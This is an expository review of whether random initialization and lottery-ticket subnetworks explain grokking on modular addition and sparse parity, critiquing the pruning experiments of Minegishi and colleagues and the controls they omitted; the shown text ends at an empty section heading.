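# Does random initialization decide whether, when and how a network groks? Lottery-ticket accounts of learning on algorithmic tasks

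## Grokking, lottery tickets and what a random seed controls

A neural network groks when it generalizes long after fitting its training data. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights, the network's initialization, and changes them a little at each step to bring the outputs closer to the right answers on a set of training examples. Accuracy on a separate test set, not used in training, shows whether the network has learned a general rule or only memorized the training examples. On some small mathematical tasks, a network gets every training example right while its test accuracy stays no better than chance for thousands of steps, and then it gets nearly every test answer right.

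Repeating such a run with different random numbers can change the result. One family of explanations uses an idea from research on pruning, the removal of weights from a network. In these accounts, some parts of the random starting network happen to suit the task, like winning tickets in a lottery, and training builds on them. If so, the starting weights determine much of the result before training begins. To test this, researchers need to define the result and check which random numbers actually changed.

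### Fitting first, generalizing later

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tables of mathematical operations with some entries missing. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the missing entries barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Delays like this were typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize in the time allowed. With more data, the two accuracies tracked each other more closely. On a task of composing permutations, with 25 to 30% of the table for training, a 1% cut in training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%, while the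 time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

Grokking is usually measured with two step counts. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) defines t_mem as the step when training accuracy passes a threshold and t_gen as the step when test accuracy passes the same threshold, which is 95% in its modular arithmetic experiments. The grokking delay is the gap between them. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a difference, while Minegishi and colleagues use the ratio t_gen/t_mem. If a network memorizes at step 1,000 and generalizes at step 10,000, doubling the speed of both moves these to 500 and 5,000, which halves the difference but leaves the ratio at 10. The ratio is therefore better at distinguishing a shorter delay from faster learning overall. However, slower memorization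 also lowers the ratio. If t_mem rises to 5,000 and t_gen stays at 10,000, the ratio drops to 2 even though the network generalizes no earlier. The two times also depend on different factors. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fits a separate formula to each, with generalization time falling as the network gains parameters and memorization time growing with the share of the network's capacity that the training set takes up.

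Some runs have not generalized when the experimenter stops them. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, treats such a run as a censored observation, as a medical study treats a patient who is still alive when the study ends. Its t_gen is later than the last step by an unknown amount. A statement that a network does not grok often means only that it had not grokked by a particular step, such as step 100,000.

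Weight decay comes up in nearly all of these experiments. It shrinks each weight by a small fixed fraction at every training step, 0.1% under the usual settings of Power and colleagues. This steers training towards solutions that work with small weights. They found that weight decay more than halved the data needed on the permutation task compared with most other interventions, although their million-step run did not use it.

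This kind of delay can occur without lottery tickets. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that ridge regression, a linear model trained with weight decay, can overfit early, generalize poorly for a long time, and then reach arbitrarily small test error. A linear model has no hidden neurons that could start out well or badly placed. Lottery-ticket accounts are therefore useful only if they explain something more than the delay, such as why one network groks sooner than another with the same settings.

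### Modular addition and sparse parity

The result of modular addition is the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers is divided by a modulus p, so 5 + 4 gives 2 when p = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs for p = 113. The network received each number as a bare symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy got close to 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds. The networks in this set-up did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint.

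Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It places the numbers on a circle and turns addition into rotation. Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, and let w = 2π/7, one seventh of a full turn. The network holds the sine and cosine of wa and wb and combines them with two school identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

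These are the cosine and sine of two sevenths of a turn. Nine sevenths is a full turn plus two sevenths, and a full turn doesn't change the cosine or sine, so the network needs no separate step to reduce the sum modulo 7. It then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which it computes from the same cosine and sine as cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The score is highest for the right answer, c = 2, where it is 1. It is 0.623 for 1 and 3, −0.223 for 0 and 4, and −0.901 for 5 and 6.

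The same calculation works with faster waves, w = 2πk/7 for k = 2 or 3. Higher values of k repeat these waves, so an odd prime p allows (p−1)/2 distinct frequencies. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap between right and wrong answers. With all three frequencies on the seven-hour clock, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong one scores −0.5. Larger moduli need several frequencies because with p = 113, a single wave gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Deleting those five reduced its performance to chance, and deleting the rest improved it slightly.

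Two networks can solve modular addition using different sets of frequencies. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56, and nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over 15. The solution also depends on architecture and training settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that simple feedforward networks have used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used three to eight, and that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism altogether.

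Sparse parity is a search problem. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe it as a light bulb wired to k of n switches, where flipping any of those k toggles the bulb. The learner sees the state of every switch and of the bulb, and has to find out which k switches matter. The input is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the k relevant ones. For example, if n = 6, k = 3 and the relevant entries are the first, third and sixth, the input (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1) has the label (−1)(−1)(+1) = +1. Flipping the sixth entry changes the label to −1, while flipping the second leaves it at +1.

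The problem is hard because every wrong set of positions, even a nearly correct one, has zero correlation with the label. To a learner that has found positions 1 and 3 but not 6, the labels still look random. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

Grokking in parity networks depends on whether the training examples are fixed or freshly drawn. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) mostly drew fresh examples at every step. Error plateaued for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but the networks had no fixed training set to memorize, so there was no grokking delay to measure. Grokking did appear when they trained on small fixed samples, but Truong and colleagues found no delay in any of their 15 sparse parity runs.

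### Winning tickets and strong tickets

Engineers had known for decades that they could prune a trained network, often of more than 90% of its weights, and lose little accuracy. Training the slimmed-down network from scratch usually went worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it goes well if the surviving weights start from the values they had in the original network. Their procedure runs as follows:

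1. Draw random starting weights and keep a copy.
2. Train the full network.
3. Prune by magnitude: remove the weights that have ended up closest to zero. A mask, a list of ones and zeros, records which weights stay and which go.
4. Rewind: set each remaining weight back to its starting value.
5. Train the remaining weights alone.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated the cycle, pruning a little each time. Removing 20% of the remaining weights per round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds.

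The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that, "when trained in isolation", can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. That is, for some mask m with few ones, training from the entry-by-entry product m ⊙ θ₀ does at least as well as training from the starting weights θ₀.

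To test whether the starting weights mattered, they kept the mask and drew new random weights. On a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, with 21% of the weights left, the rewound ticket reached its lowest validation loss (error on held-out images) 2.51 times faster than the redrawn one and was half a percentage point more accurate. However, two of their image-recognition networks kept or even improved their accuracy when moderately pruned and given redrawn weights, so a mask can be useful without its original weights.

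The hypothesis concerns what a network contains. Frankle and Carbin also make a conjecture about how the full network learns, which they describe as untested. They suggest that ordinary training finds a well-initialized subset of the weights and trains it. Lottery-ticket accounts of grokking need something like this conjecture, but finding a winning ticket does not establish it, because the mask comes from step 3, after training. The same caution applies to the "grokked tickets" of Minegishi and colleagues, whose masks come from networks that have already generalized.

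A strong ticket is a subnetwork that performs well with its random weights unchanged. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) found one inside a large random image-recognition network that matched the performance of a smaller, normally trained network. Their algorithm gives every weight a score, keeps the weights with the highest scores and uses the training data to adjust only the scores. The subnetwork therefore still depends on the data, which determine the mask (which weights are kept) but not the weights' values.

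*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for every target network with bounded weights, a random network of twice the depth and sufficient width very probably contains a strong ticket, a subnetwork that computes almost the same function. It also showed that no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best such subnetwork. The theorem covers every target, including networks that have only memorized their training set. A wide random network therefore contains tickets for memorizing as well as for generalizing, so the existence of tickets cannot by itself explain why a network that groks ends training at one that generalizes.

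### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

A computer draws its random numbers from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the seed. In a training run the seed may control:

- the starting weights;
- the data split, meaning which examples go into the training set and which into the test set;
- the batch order, where each step uses only some of the training examples;
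- dropout, a technique that switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each step.

Studies differ in which of these sources of randomness they include. Power and colleagues split their tables at random, trained in batches and used dropout in one variant. Nanda and colleagues computed every step from the whole training set, so their runs had no batch order to vary. The experimenter chooses the initialization scale, which is the overall size of the starting weights, and the seed then determines the particular draw at that scale.

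A difference between two seeds is therefore weak evidence about starting weights. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10, starting every run from the same pretrained weights. The seed changed only the data split and the batch order, so initialization could not explain differences between runs. Within the allotted time, 74 of 300 seeds reached 70% accuracy on held-out sums. With stronger weight decay, the jump in accuracy came anywhere from about the 320th to the 760th pass through the data across ten seeds. Held-out accuracy lagged only briefly behind training accuracy in these runs, so they are better evidence about generalization within a time limit than about long delays.

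Fixing the seed does not fix everything either. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each addition rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips and multi-core processors split long sums into parts, and the order of addition can differ between machines or settings. Ootani reran the 300 seeds with four processor threads instead of one. This changed only the order of summation, but 49 seeds had a different outcome. Of these, 21 stopped generalizing and 28 started, so the number that generalized rose only from 74 to 81.

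Training noise comes from batch order, dropout and summation order, which all take effect after initialization. The data split is separate from both the starting weights and this noise, so a careful experiment has to hold it fixed independently.

Such extreme sensitivity also complicates the idea that initialization decides the outcome. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights can lead to a vastly different trained network. The starting weights determine the result of a fully repeatable run, but only in the sense that the last digit of any number in the program would too. A lottery-ticket account has to make a stronger claim, that some feature of the starting weights, measurable before training, predicts the result and still predicts it when the noise changes.

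### Whether, when and which

Different studies support the claims that initialization affects whether a network generalizes, when it learns and which solution it reaches. Edelman and colleagues argue that success on sparse parity with few examples depends on lucky neurons, hidden neurons whose starting weights let them find the relevant inputs from less data than most. Barak and colleagues found that learning times stayed close together when they trained repeatedly from the same starting weights on different random examples, but shifted when they used new starting weights. The main source for the third claim is He, Wang and colleagues (2026). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes frequencies competing inside each neuron, with the starting weights favouring one of them.

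Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. Two networks could grok at the same step but use different frequencies, or settle on the same frequencies thousands of steps apart. He and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the complete addition table with no test set. Those runs can show which frequency comes to dominate a neuron, but not whether or when the network would have generalized from part of the table. Barak and colleagues measured learning times on a stream of fresh examples, where networks do not first memorize a training set, so those times do not measure a delay between memorization and generalization. A success rate on sparse parity, where every network has to find the same k inputs, is not evidence about how a network comes to use frequency 14 rather than 15.

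## Retraining pruned networks from their original starting weights

Pruning experiments mainly test what determines when a network groks. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo reported the main experiments in *Grokking Tickets* (2023) and published a longer version, *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, in 2025. They trained a network until it grokked, used its final weights to decide which connections to keep, and then retrained only those connections from their original starting values. The pruned network generalized much sooner than the full one.

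One possible reason is that the surviving starting weights already suited the task. However, a pruned network is also sparser, has a smaller total starting weight, and uses a mask taken from a network that has already solved the problem. Minegishi and colleagues tested the effects of total starting weight and sparsity separately.

### Addition modulo 67

In the journal version, the network learns addition modulo 67 from 40% of 2,211 pairs of numbers, or about 884 examples. That total equals the number of ways to choose two different numbers from 67 when order does not count, so each pair appears in only one order. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple feedforward network. It turns each number into a list of 500 values, called an embedding, adds the two lists and passes the result through 48 hidden neurons. It then turns the neurons' outputs into another list of 500 values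 and uses that list to score each of the 67 possible answers. The network has about 115,000 weights.

Because the network adds the two embeddings, it gives the same output for 5 + 4 and 4 + 5. The 2023 version describes a table of all 4,489 ordered pairs, in which a network of this design could get roughly 40% of the test pairs right just by memorizing their reversed versions in the training set. Listing each pair in only one order removes that shortcut.

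The optimizer is AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1.0. This standard method applies weight decay separately from the gradient-based update.

Minegishi and colleagues followed Frankle and Carbin's procedure, but pruned only after the full network had generalized. They ranked the weights of all layers together by absolute value and removed the smallest; the fraction removed is the pruning rate. They pruned once instead of in several rounds because they were not looking for the smallest possible ticket. For example, a weight that grew from 0.02 to 0.5 would be kept and reset to 0.02, while one that shrank from 0.3 to 0.001 would be removed. They then trained the ticket with the same settings as the full network.

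At a pruning rate of 0.6, about 46,000 weights remain. In the 2023 version, the full MLP needed more than 25,000 passes through the training data to generalize, and the ticket needed about 5,000. The result is useful as evidence about what causes the delay, but it doesn't save any training overall because finding the mask requires the long run first.

In the journal version, the delay ratio t_gen/t_mem is lowest at a pruning rate of about 0.7. At 0.9 the ticket fails to generalize. Memorization also slows at high pruning rates, which by itself lowers the ratio. Slower memorization cannot fully explain the low ratio at 0.7, however, because the 2023 version also reports generalization time on its own, and it was also shortest at 0.7.

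Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the network pruned at 0.9 lacks capacity. It still has about 11,500 weights, or 13 for every training example, so the number of weights alone does not establish whether capacity is the problem. Pruning in one step may also have contributed, since gradual pruning matters most when few weights will remain.

The comparison's results are averages and standard deviations over three seeds. A fivefold difference in generalization time is unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs, but three runs give much weaker evidence about how often a network succeeds. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), 12 of 20 dense networks grokked modular addition within 40,000 passes through the data. At that rate, three runs would all succeed about one time in five, so an experimenter could easily miss that the network often fails.

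### Transformers, parity and handwritten digits

Tickets also shortened the delay in a one-layer transformer with 500-dimensional embeddings, but the pruning rate mattered more there. In the 2023 experiments, the MLP ticket generalized at most of the rates tried, while the transformer ticket generalized fully only at certain rates. Minegishi and colleagues point out that pruning a transformer's attention layer removes entries from the matrices that compute how strongly the input symbols influence one another, instead of cutting direct connections between neurons.

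The journal version extends the result to several other modular operations, polynomial regression (predicting the value of a polynomial), sparse parity and handwritten digit recognition. This range of tasks makes it unlikely that the speed-up is specific to modular addition, but pruning may help for different reasons on different tasks. On sparse parity, only a few inputs matter, so a good solution needs few connections. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites work by Merrill and colleagues showing that, during training on this task, a dense subnetwork that memorizes competes with a sparse one that generalizes. Once the sparse subnetwork dominates, pruning would mostly remove what remains of the dense one.

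The digit experiment needs more caution because networks normally learn to recognize digits without a long delay. To produce one, Minegishi and colleagues trained on only 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made the starting weights eight times their usual size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking outside algorithmic data generally depends on inflating the starting weights in this way. The digit result therefore shows that a ticket can shorten a delay that the experimenters created by enlarging the starting weights. Removing weights also lowers the total size of the starting weights, which could itself explain the shorter delay.

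### Dense networks with the same starting norm

A norm measures the total size of a network's weights. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. According to several theories of grokking, generalization is delayed because the network takes time to reach a suitable norm. A ticket that starts closer to that norm could therefore generalize sooner, regardless of which connections it contains.

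To test this, Minegishi and colleagues shrank all the starting weights of a full network by the same factor, chosen so that its norm equalled the ticket's:

r_p = ‖m ⊙ θ₀‖_p / ‖θ₀‖_p, where m is the ticket's mask, θ₀ is the full set of starting weights, and p is 1 or 2.

Suppose a network had four starting weights: 1, −2, 2 and 4. Their L1 norm is 9 and their L2 norm is 5. If the mask removes the 4, the remaining weights have an L1 norm of 5 and an L2 norm of 3. To match the L2 norm, the experimenter multiplies all four original weights by 3/5, which gives 0.6, −1.2, 1.2 and 2.4. Matching the L1 norm takes a factor of 5/9 instead. If a large network keeps 40% of its weights and the surviving weights started at typical sizes, the factors would be about 0.63 for L2 and 0.4 for L1.

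The ticket generalized much faster than either of the shrunken dense networks, and the transformer gave similar results. This is good evidence against the idea that a ticket learns quickly only because its starting weights are small, since the dense networks had the same starting norm as the ticket and, apart from the overall scaling factor, the same pattern of starting weights.

The control equalizes the norm only at the start. During training, the L2 norms of the ticket and the dense networks converged to similar values, while the ticket's L1 norm ended up smaller. Minegishi and colleagues take this as a sign that the useful weights had become stronger. But pruning itself tends to produce this pattern, because a network with fewer nonzero weights usually has a smaller L1 norm for the same L2 norm.

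A stricter control would match the norm throughout training. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) used such a control for a different intervention, an extra training objective that pushed the networks' internal representations towards the structure of the correct solution. The fastest run generalized after 2,000 passes through the data, 2.75 times sooner than an ordinary run with the same seed, although some other runs stalled. The extra objective also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. When the experimenters forced ordinary runs to follow the same norm at every pass, with the same seed, starting weights and data split, none of the 15 generalized.

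In that experiment, how the norm changed during training did not account for the speed-up. The same test on a grokked ticket would show whether it matters there. The experiment also bears on lottery-ticket accounts because the useful structure came from a training objective and could shorten the delay without any change to the starting weights.

### Equally sparse networks

The second rival explanation is that having fewer weights makes a network generalize sooner. Minegishi and colleagues compared the ticket with networks that had the same starting weights and the same pruning rate, but whose masks came from methods that prune before training:

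- Random pruning gives every weight a random score and removes those with the lowest.
- SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. It removes the weights with the smallest products, ignoring sign, because they appear to affect the error least.
- GraSP estimates how removing each weight would affect the flow of gradients through the network. It removes the weights whose loss would harm that flow least or help it most.
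- SynFlow uses no training data. It makes all weights positive, feeds in an input made up entirely of ones, and repeatedly removes the weights that contribute least to the output.

On modular addition, networks pruned with SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow all did worse than the full network, and some did worse than the randomly pruned one. The grokked ticket had the same number of weights as these pruned networks but generalized much sooner. So whether removing 60% of the weights shortens the delay depends on which weights are removed.

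These baselines are weaker than they look, however. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow on image recognition. They randomly shuffled each mask within each layer, which changed the positions of the surviving weights but not their number. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. It also held up when they kept the mask and drew new starting weights. The methods were choosing how much to prune from each layer, and their choices of individual weights added nothing. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that this is probably because neither change did much to the distribution of the surviving weights' values.

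Even on image tasks, these methods stop working at much lower pruning rates than pruning after training does. On one standard network tested by Frankle and colleagues, SNIP and SynFlow matched the full network's accuracy with up to 59% of the weights removed, compared with 20% for random pruning and 93.1% for magnitude pruning after training. Their failure on modular addition shows that they did not find good subnetworks there, but it is only weak evidence that the starting weights contained none.

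The comparison also does not control for the share of weights kept in each layer. The grokked mask comes from ranking all weights together, so it can keep most of one layer and little of another. Random pruning removes about the same share of every layer, and the other three methods each produce their own shares. Part of the ticket's advantage could come from keeping a more suitable share of each layer. Shuffling the grokked mask within each layer would test this, because it would preserve the shares but change which weights are kept. In image networks pruned after training, such shuffling reduces accuracy, so the shares are probably not the whole explanation on modular addition either.

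The experiments of Minegishi and colleagues show that a fixed sparse network need not generalize sooner, but other kinds of sparsity do speed up grokking. *Sparsity Moves Computation* used a mixture of experts, in which each input goes through only some of several small subnetworks. All 20 of these networks grokked modular addition within 40,000 passes, compared with 12 of the 20 dense networks. In the five-seed comparison, the mixture reached 99% test accuracy after about 8,700 passes and the dense network after about 24,000. A version with a single expert, and so no choice of route, brought no speed-up. Dropout brought a speed-up similar to the mixture's. Neither the mixture nor dropout needs a mask from a network that has already grokked.

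### Generalizing without weight decay

Minegishi and colleagues also trained tickets without weight decay. At a pruning rate of 0.81, which leaves about 22,000 weights, the MLP ticket still generalized. They conclude that weight decay is needed to find a good subnetwork but not to train it afterwards.

The result depends on the pruning rate. In the 2023 transformer experiments, no rate gave full generalization without weight decay. The tickets' accuracy stayed close to chance (about 1.5% with 67 possible answers) at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, and was also low at 0.9. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that too little pruning leaves redundant connections and too much removes useful ones.

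Dense networks can also generalize without weight decay under some conditions, so this ability is not unique to tickets. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a dense two-layer MLP trained without weight decay on 80% of the data reliably reached perfect test accuracy on modular addition. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the L2 norm rose throughout training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that delayed generalization can occur without weight decay in a simplified model, although regularization (any pressure towards simpler solutions) can change the length of the delay.

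In practice, weight decay often has a large effect. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that it was the dominant influence on dense networks learning addition modulo 97, and that it worked only within a narrow range. Ootani found a similar range in the small transformer that learned addition modulo 10. Two of ten seeds generalized without weight decay, nine of ten with a weight decay of 0.1, and none of ten at 1.0. The pruned MLP's success is therefore best compared with the same dense MLP's, trained on the same data for the same time.

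Weight decay also helped produce the ticket. The mask came from a network trained with weight decay, and pruning removes the weights that ended that first run close to zero, many of them probably because weight decay had shrunk them. Setting these weights to zero before the second run gives the ticket much of the benefit of weight decay in advance. The experiment shows that the second run does not need weight decay, but not that favourable starting weights make it unnecessary from the beginning.

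### The argument by elimination

Minegishi and colleagues considered smaller weights, greater sparsity and good structure as explanations for the ticket's speed. They rejected the first two and concluded that the third must be right. That argument depends on the list being complete, but the list omits the share of weights kept in each layer, for example. "Good structure" is also broad enough to cover almost anything else that distinguishes the ticket from the controls.

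Even if good structure is the right explanation, it may not have existed before training, because the mask comes from the trained network. With 115,000 entries, the mask is large enough to record much of what the first run learned, such as which neurons the network used and how they were connected. The ticket might then generalize early because the mask already contains part of a solution. Masks from earlier in the first run helped less, which fits this explanation but also fits the possibility that training gradually identified starting weights that were good all along.

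The 2023 version goes further and suggests that the random starting values already contain reasonably good representations, because the ticket's neurons develop regular waves, like those in a network that has grokked, within the first 2,000 passes. In the full network, the neurons showed no particular frequency at initialization or during memorization. However, the ticket's waves would appear just as early if the mask steered training towards them, even if the starting weights did not already resemble waves.

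The most useful missing control is to keep the ticket's mask but draw new starting weights, as Frankle and Carbin did on images. If the new network generalized just as early as the ticket, the mask alone would explain the speed-up, but if it took much longer, the original values would matter too. Minegishi and colleagues did not run this comparison. They found masks that improved a network without any weight updates, but that method also uses the training data to choose the mask.

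*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) compares the starting weights directly with the finished solution in a small artificial setting, where features of the trained network appear as exact patterns of positive and negative weights. After pruning and rewinding, the places in the network that would later hold a finished pattern were much more likely than others to match it with at most one wrong sign. Training then corrected the remaining signs. The ticket therefore began close to its eventual solution, as lottery-ticket accounts predict. But the measurements were made after the mask had removed the other weights, and the mask was chosen using the results of training, so the closeness partly reflects that choice.

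## What a pruning mask carries: the starting weights or the results of training

A grokked ticket combines starting weights drawn before training with a mask made after it, so either could be the reason that it generalizes early. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the mask and the weights independently. That gives four sparse networks, all with the same number of connections:

| | Original starting weights | Fresh starting weights |
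|---|---|---|
| **Mask from the grokked network** | This is the grokked ticket, which generalizes early. | Early generalization would show that the mask helps without its original weights. A long delay would show that it needs weights that fit it. |
| **Random mask** | A long delay would show that the choice of connections matters. | This is the baseline. Over many draws, it would show whether the original weights were unusually lucky. |

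Minegishi and colleagues ran only the two combinations with the original weights, and showed that the choice of connections matters. They did not apply a grokked mask to fresh weights in any experiment, including those in the appendices.

Early generalization with fresh weights would be easy to interpret, but a long delay would not. Suppose that neuron 1 in the first network came to use frequency 14, and the mask kept the connections that suit that frequency. In a network with fresh weights, neuron 1 might lean towards frequency 30, and the old mask would interfere with learning it. The delay could therefore occur even if the new weights were just as good as the old ones, because the mask was made for a different network.

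### When the mask becomes useful

To find out when the mask becomes useful, Minegishi and colleagues took a mask every 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) during the first run, applied each one to the same starting weights, and retrained. Masks from before about epoch 25,000 gave tickets that did not fully generalize. Each ticket's test accuracy matched the full network's at the time they took the mask.

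The starting weights were the same every time, so they always contained the good subset that the later masks selected. The early masks removed connections that the network needed. Choosing the right subset by weight size therefore required information that became available only as the full network generalized.

However, weight size may be slow to show which weights matter. In the artificial setting of *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, masks chosen by comparing the network's internal patterns with the known solution recovered more of that solution early in training than masks chosen by weight size. The size-based masks caught up later, once training had enlarged the weights that mattered. A similar lag could explain why early masks fail on modular addition, although using the toy study's method there would require already knowing what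 the solution looks like.

Minegishi and colleagues also measured how fast the mask changes, using the Jaccard distance. This is the number of connections that only one of two masks keeps, divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. If one mask keeps connections 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the next keeps 3, 4, 5 and 6, four of the six connections are in only one mask, so the distance is 4/6, or about 0.67. Identical masks have a distance of 0. Two unrelated random masks that each keep 40% of a large layer have a distance of about 0.75, because about 64% of the connections are in at least one mask and 48% are in only one.

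On modular addition, the masks changed fastest between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was also rising fastest. Polynomial regression and sparse parity gave similar results. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that changes in structure drive generalization, but the timing doesn't establish this. The mask and the test accuracy depend on the same weights, so both will change quickly whenever training changes those weights quickly. Measurements 2,000 epochs apart are also too coarse to show which changed first.

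The patterns in the late masks are more informative. On modular addition, these masks contain regular bands that match the waves in the trained weights, whereas masks from random pruning, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow have no such bands. A simplified case shows where the bands come from. Suppose a neuron has one weight for each of the 67 input numbers, and these weights follow a wave after training. The 40% of weights that are largest in magnitude lie within 36 degrees of a peak or trough, so keeping only those leaves a band of connections around each peak and trough.

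One could read the neuron's frequency and the rough positions of its peaks and troughs from such a mask alone. The mask does not show which bands are positive, because a wave and its upside-down copy produce the same mask. The signs would have to come from the starting weights or from retraining. Still, a banded mask already contains much of the solution, which makes it less surprising that the ticket's neurons develop waves within 2,000 epochs.

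### Pruning a network that has already memorized

Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether a network can generalize through pruning alone. They used edge-popup, the algorithm with which Ramanujan and colleagues found strong tickets in random image-recognition networks. It leaves the weights fixed and trains only the scores that decide which connections to keep. For the connection from neuron i to neuron j, the update is:

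s_ij ← s_ij − α · (∂L/∂I_j) · Z_i · w_ij

Here α is the learning rate, Z_i is the output of neuron i, and w_ij is the fixed weight. The term ∂L/∂I_j is the rate at which the error L changes as the total input to neuron j increases. Suppose α = 0.1, ∂L/∂I_j = −0.5, Z_i = 2 and w_ij = 0.3. The score then rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.03, because the connection pushes neuron j's input in the direction that reduces the error. A connection that pushes the input the other way loses score and may drop out of the mask.

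They started from a network that had memorized its training data and compared three ways of continuing. The average test accuracies were:

| Method | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Edge-popup with fixed weights | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Edge-popup with weight updates and weight decay | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

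Removing connections was enough to bring a memorizing network to 92% test accuracy. The network therefore already contained most of a generalizing solution, but other connections interfered with it.

The result is only weak evidence about initialization, though, because the fixed weights had already been through the training that produced memorization. Ordinary training from the same point reached 100% by epoch 1,400, while the full network in the main experiment needed around 25,000 epochs from its random start. Either the memorizing network had already made much progress toward the general rule, or generalization was much faster in this set-up. Running edge-popup on the original random weights would test whether they contain a strong ticket for modular addition.

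Minegishi and colleagues also use graph properties to describe good structure, such as the average number of steps between two neurons along the network's connections. During ordinary training, this average path length increased as test accuracy rose. But during edge-popup with fixed weights, it fell slightly, from 1.964 to 1.959, while accuracy rose from 68% to 92%. A longer average path therefore does not reliably indicate that a network generalizes.

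### Fresh weights and shuffled masks on images

Research on image recognition has tested the combinations of mask and weights that the grokking experiments left out. In Frankle and Carbin's original tests, a small digit-recognition network kept its full accuracy until fewer than about 3% of its weights remained, as long as those weights had their original starting values. With the same masks but new random starting weights, accuracy began to fall when about 21% remained, so the mask alone was not enough to preserve that network's accuracy at smaller sizes.

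Other architectures give different answers. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared three image-recognition networks: ResNet-18 and VGG11, which scan an image with small filters, and a small vision transformer. They trained an ordinary version of each and a Bayesian version, in which every weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. They removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round, until about 1.2% were left, and then altered the resulting tickets in four ways:

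- They kept the mask and drew new starting weights.
- They shuffled the mask within each layer, so that every layer kept its share of connections.
- They gave every layer a random mask with the same share of connections.
- They shuffled the mask across the whole network, which could leave a small layer with no connections at all.

The unaltered ticket was the most accurate in every case. For ResNet-18 and VGG11, fresh weights and shuffling within layers both came close to it, while the other two kinds of shuffling removed the ticket's advantage. So for these networks, most of the benefit came from how many connections each layer kept. Fresh weights did slightly better than within-layer shuffling, so the exact choice of connections seems to have helped a little too. The smaller gaps are uncertain because the error bars come from repeated predictions by a trained Bayesian network, not from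 repeated training runs.

Changing either the vision transformer's original mask or its original weights removed most of the advantage. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the filters in ResNet-18 and VGG11 are already suited to images, while a transformer has to learn more of that structure from the data. If so, the result on modular addition could also depend on the architecture. An MLP ticket might work with fresh weights where a transformer ticket does not, so the experiment would have to test both architectures.

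### Matching neurons before moving a mask

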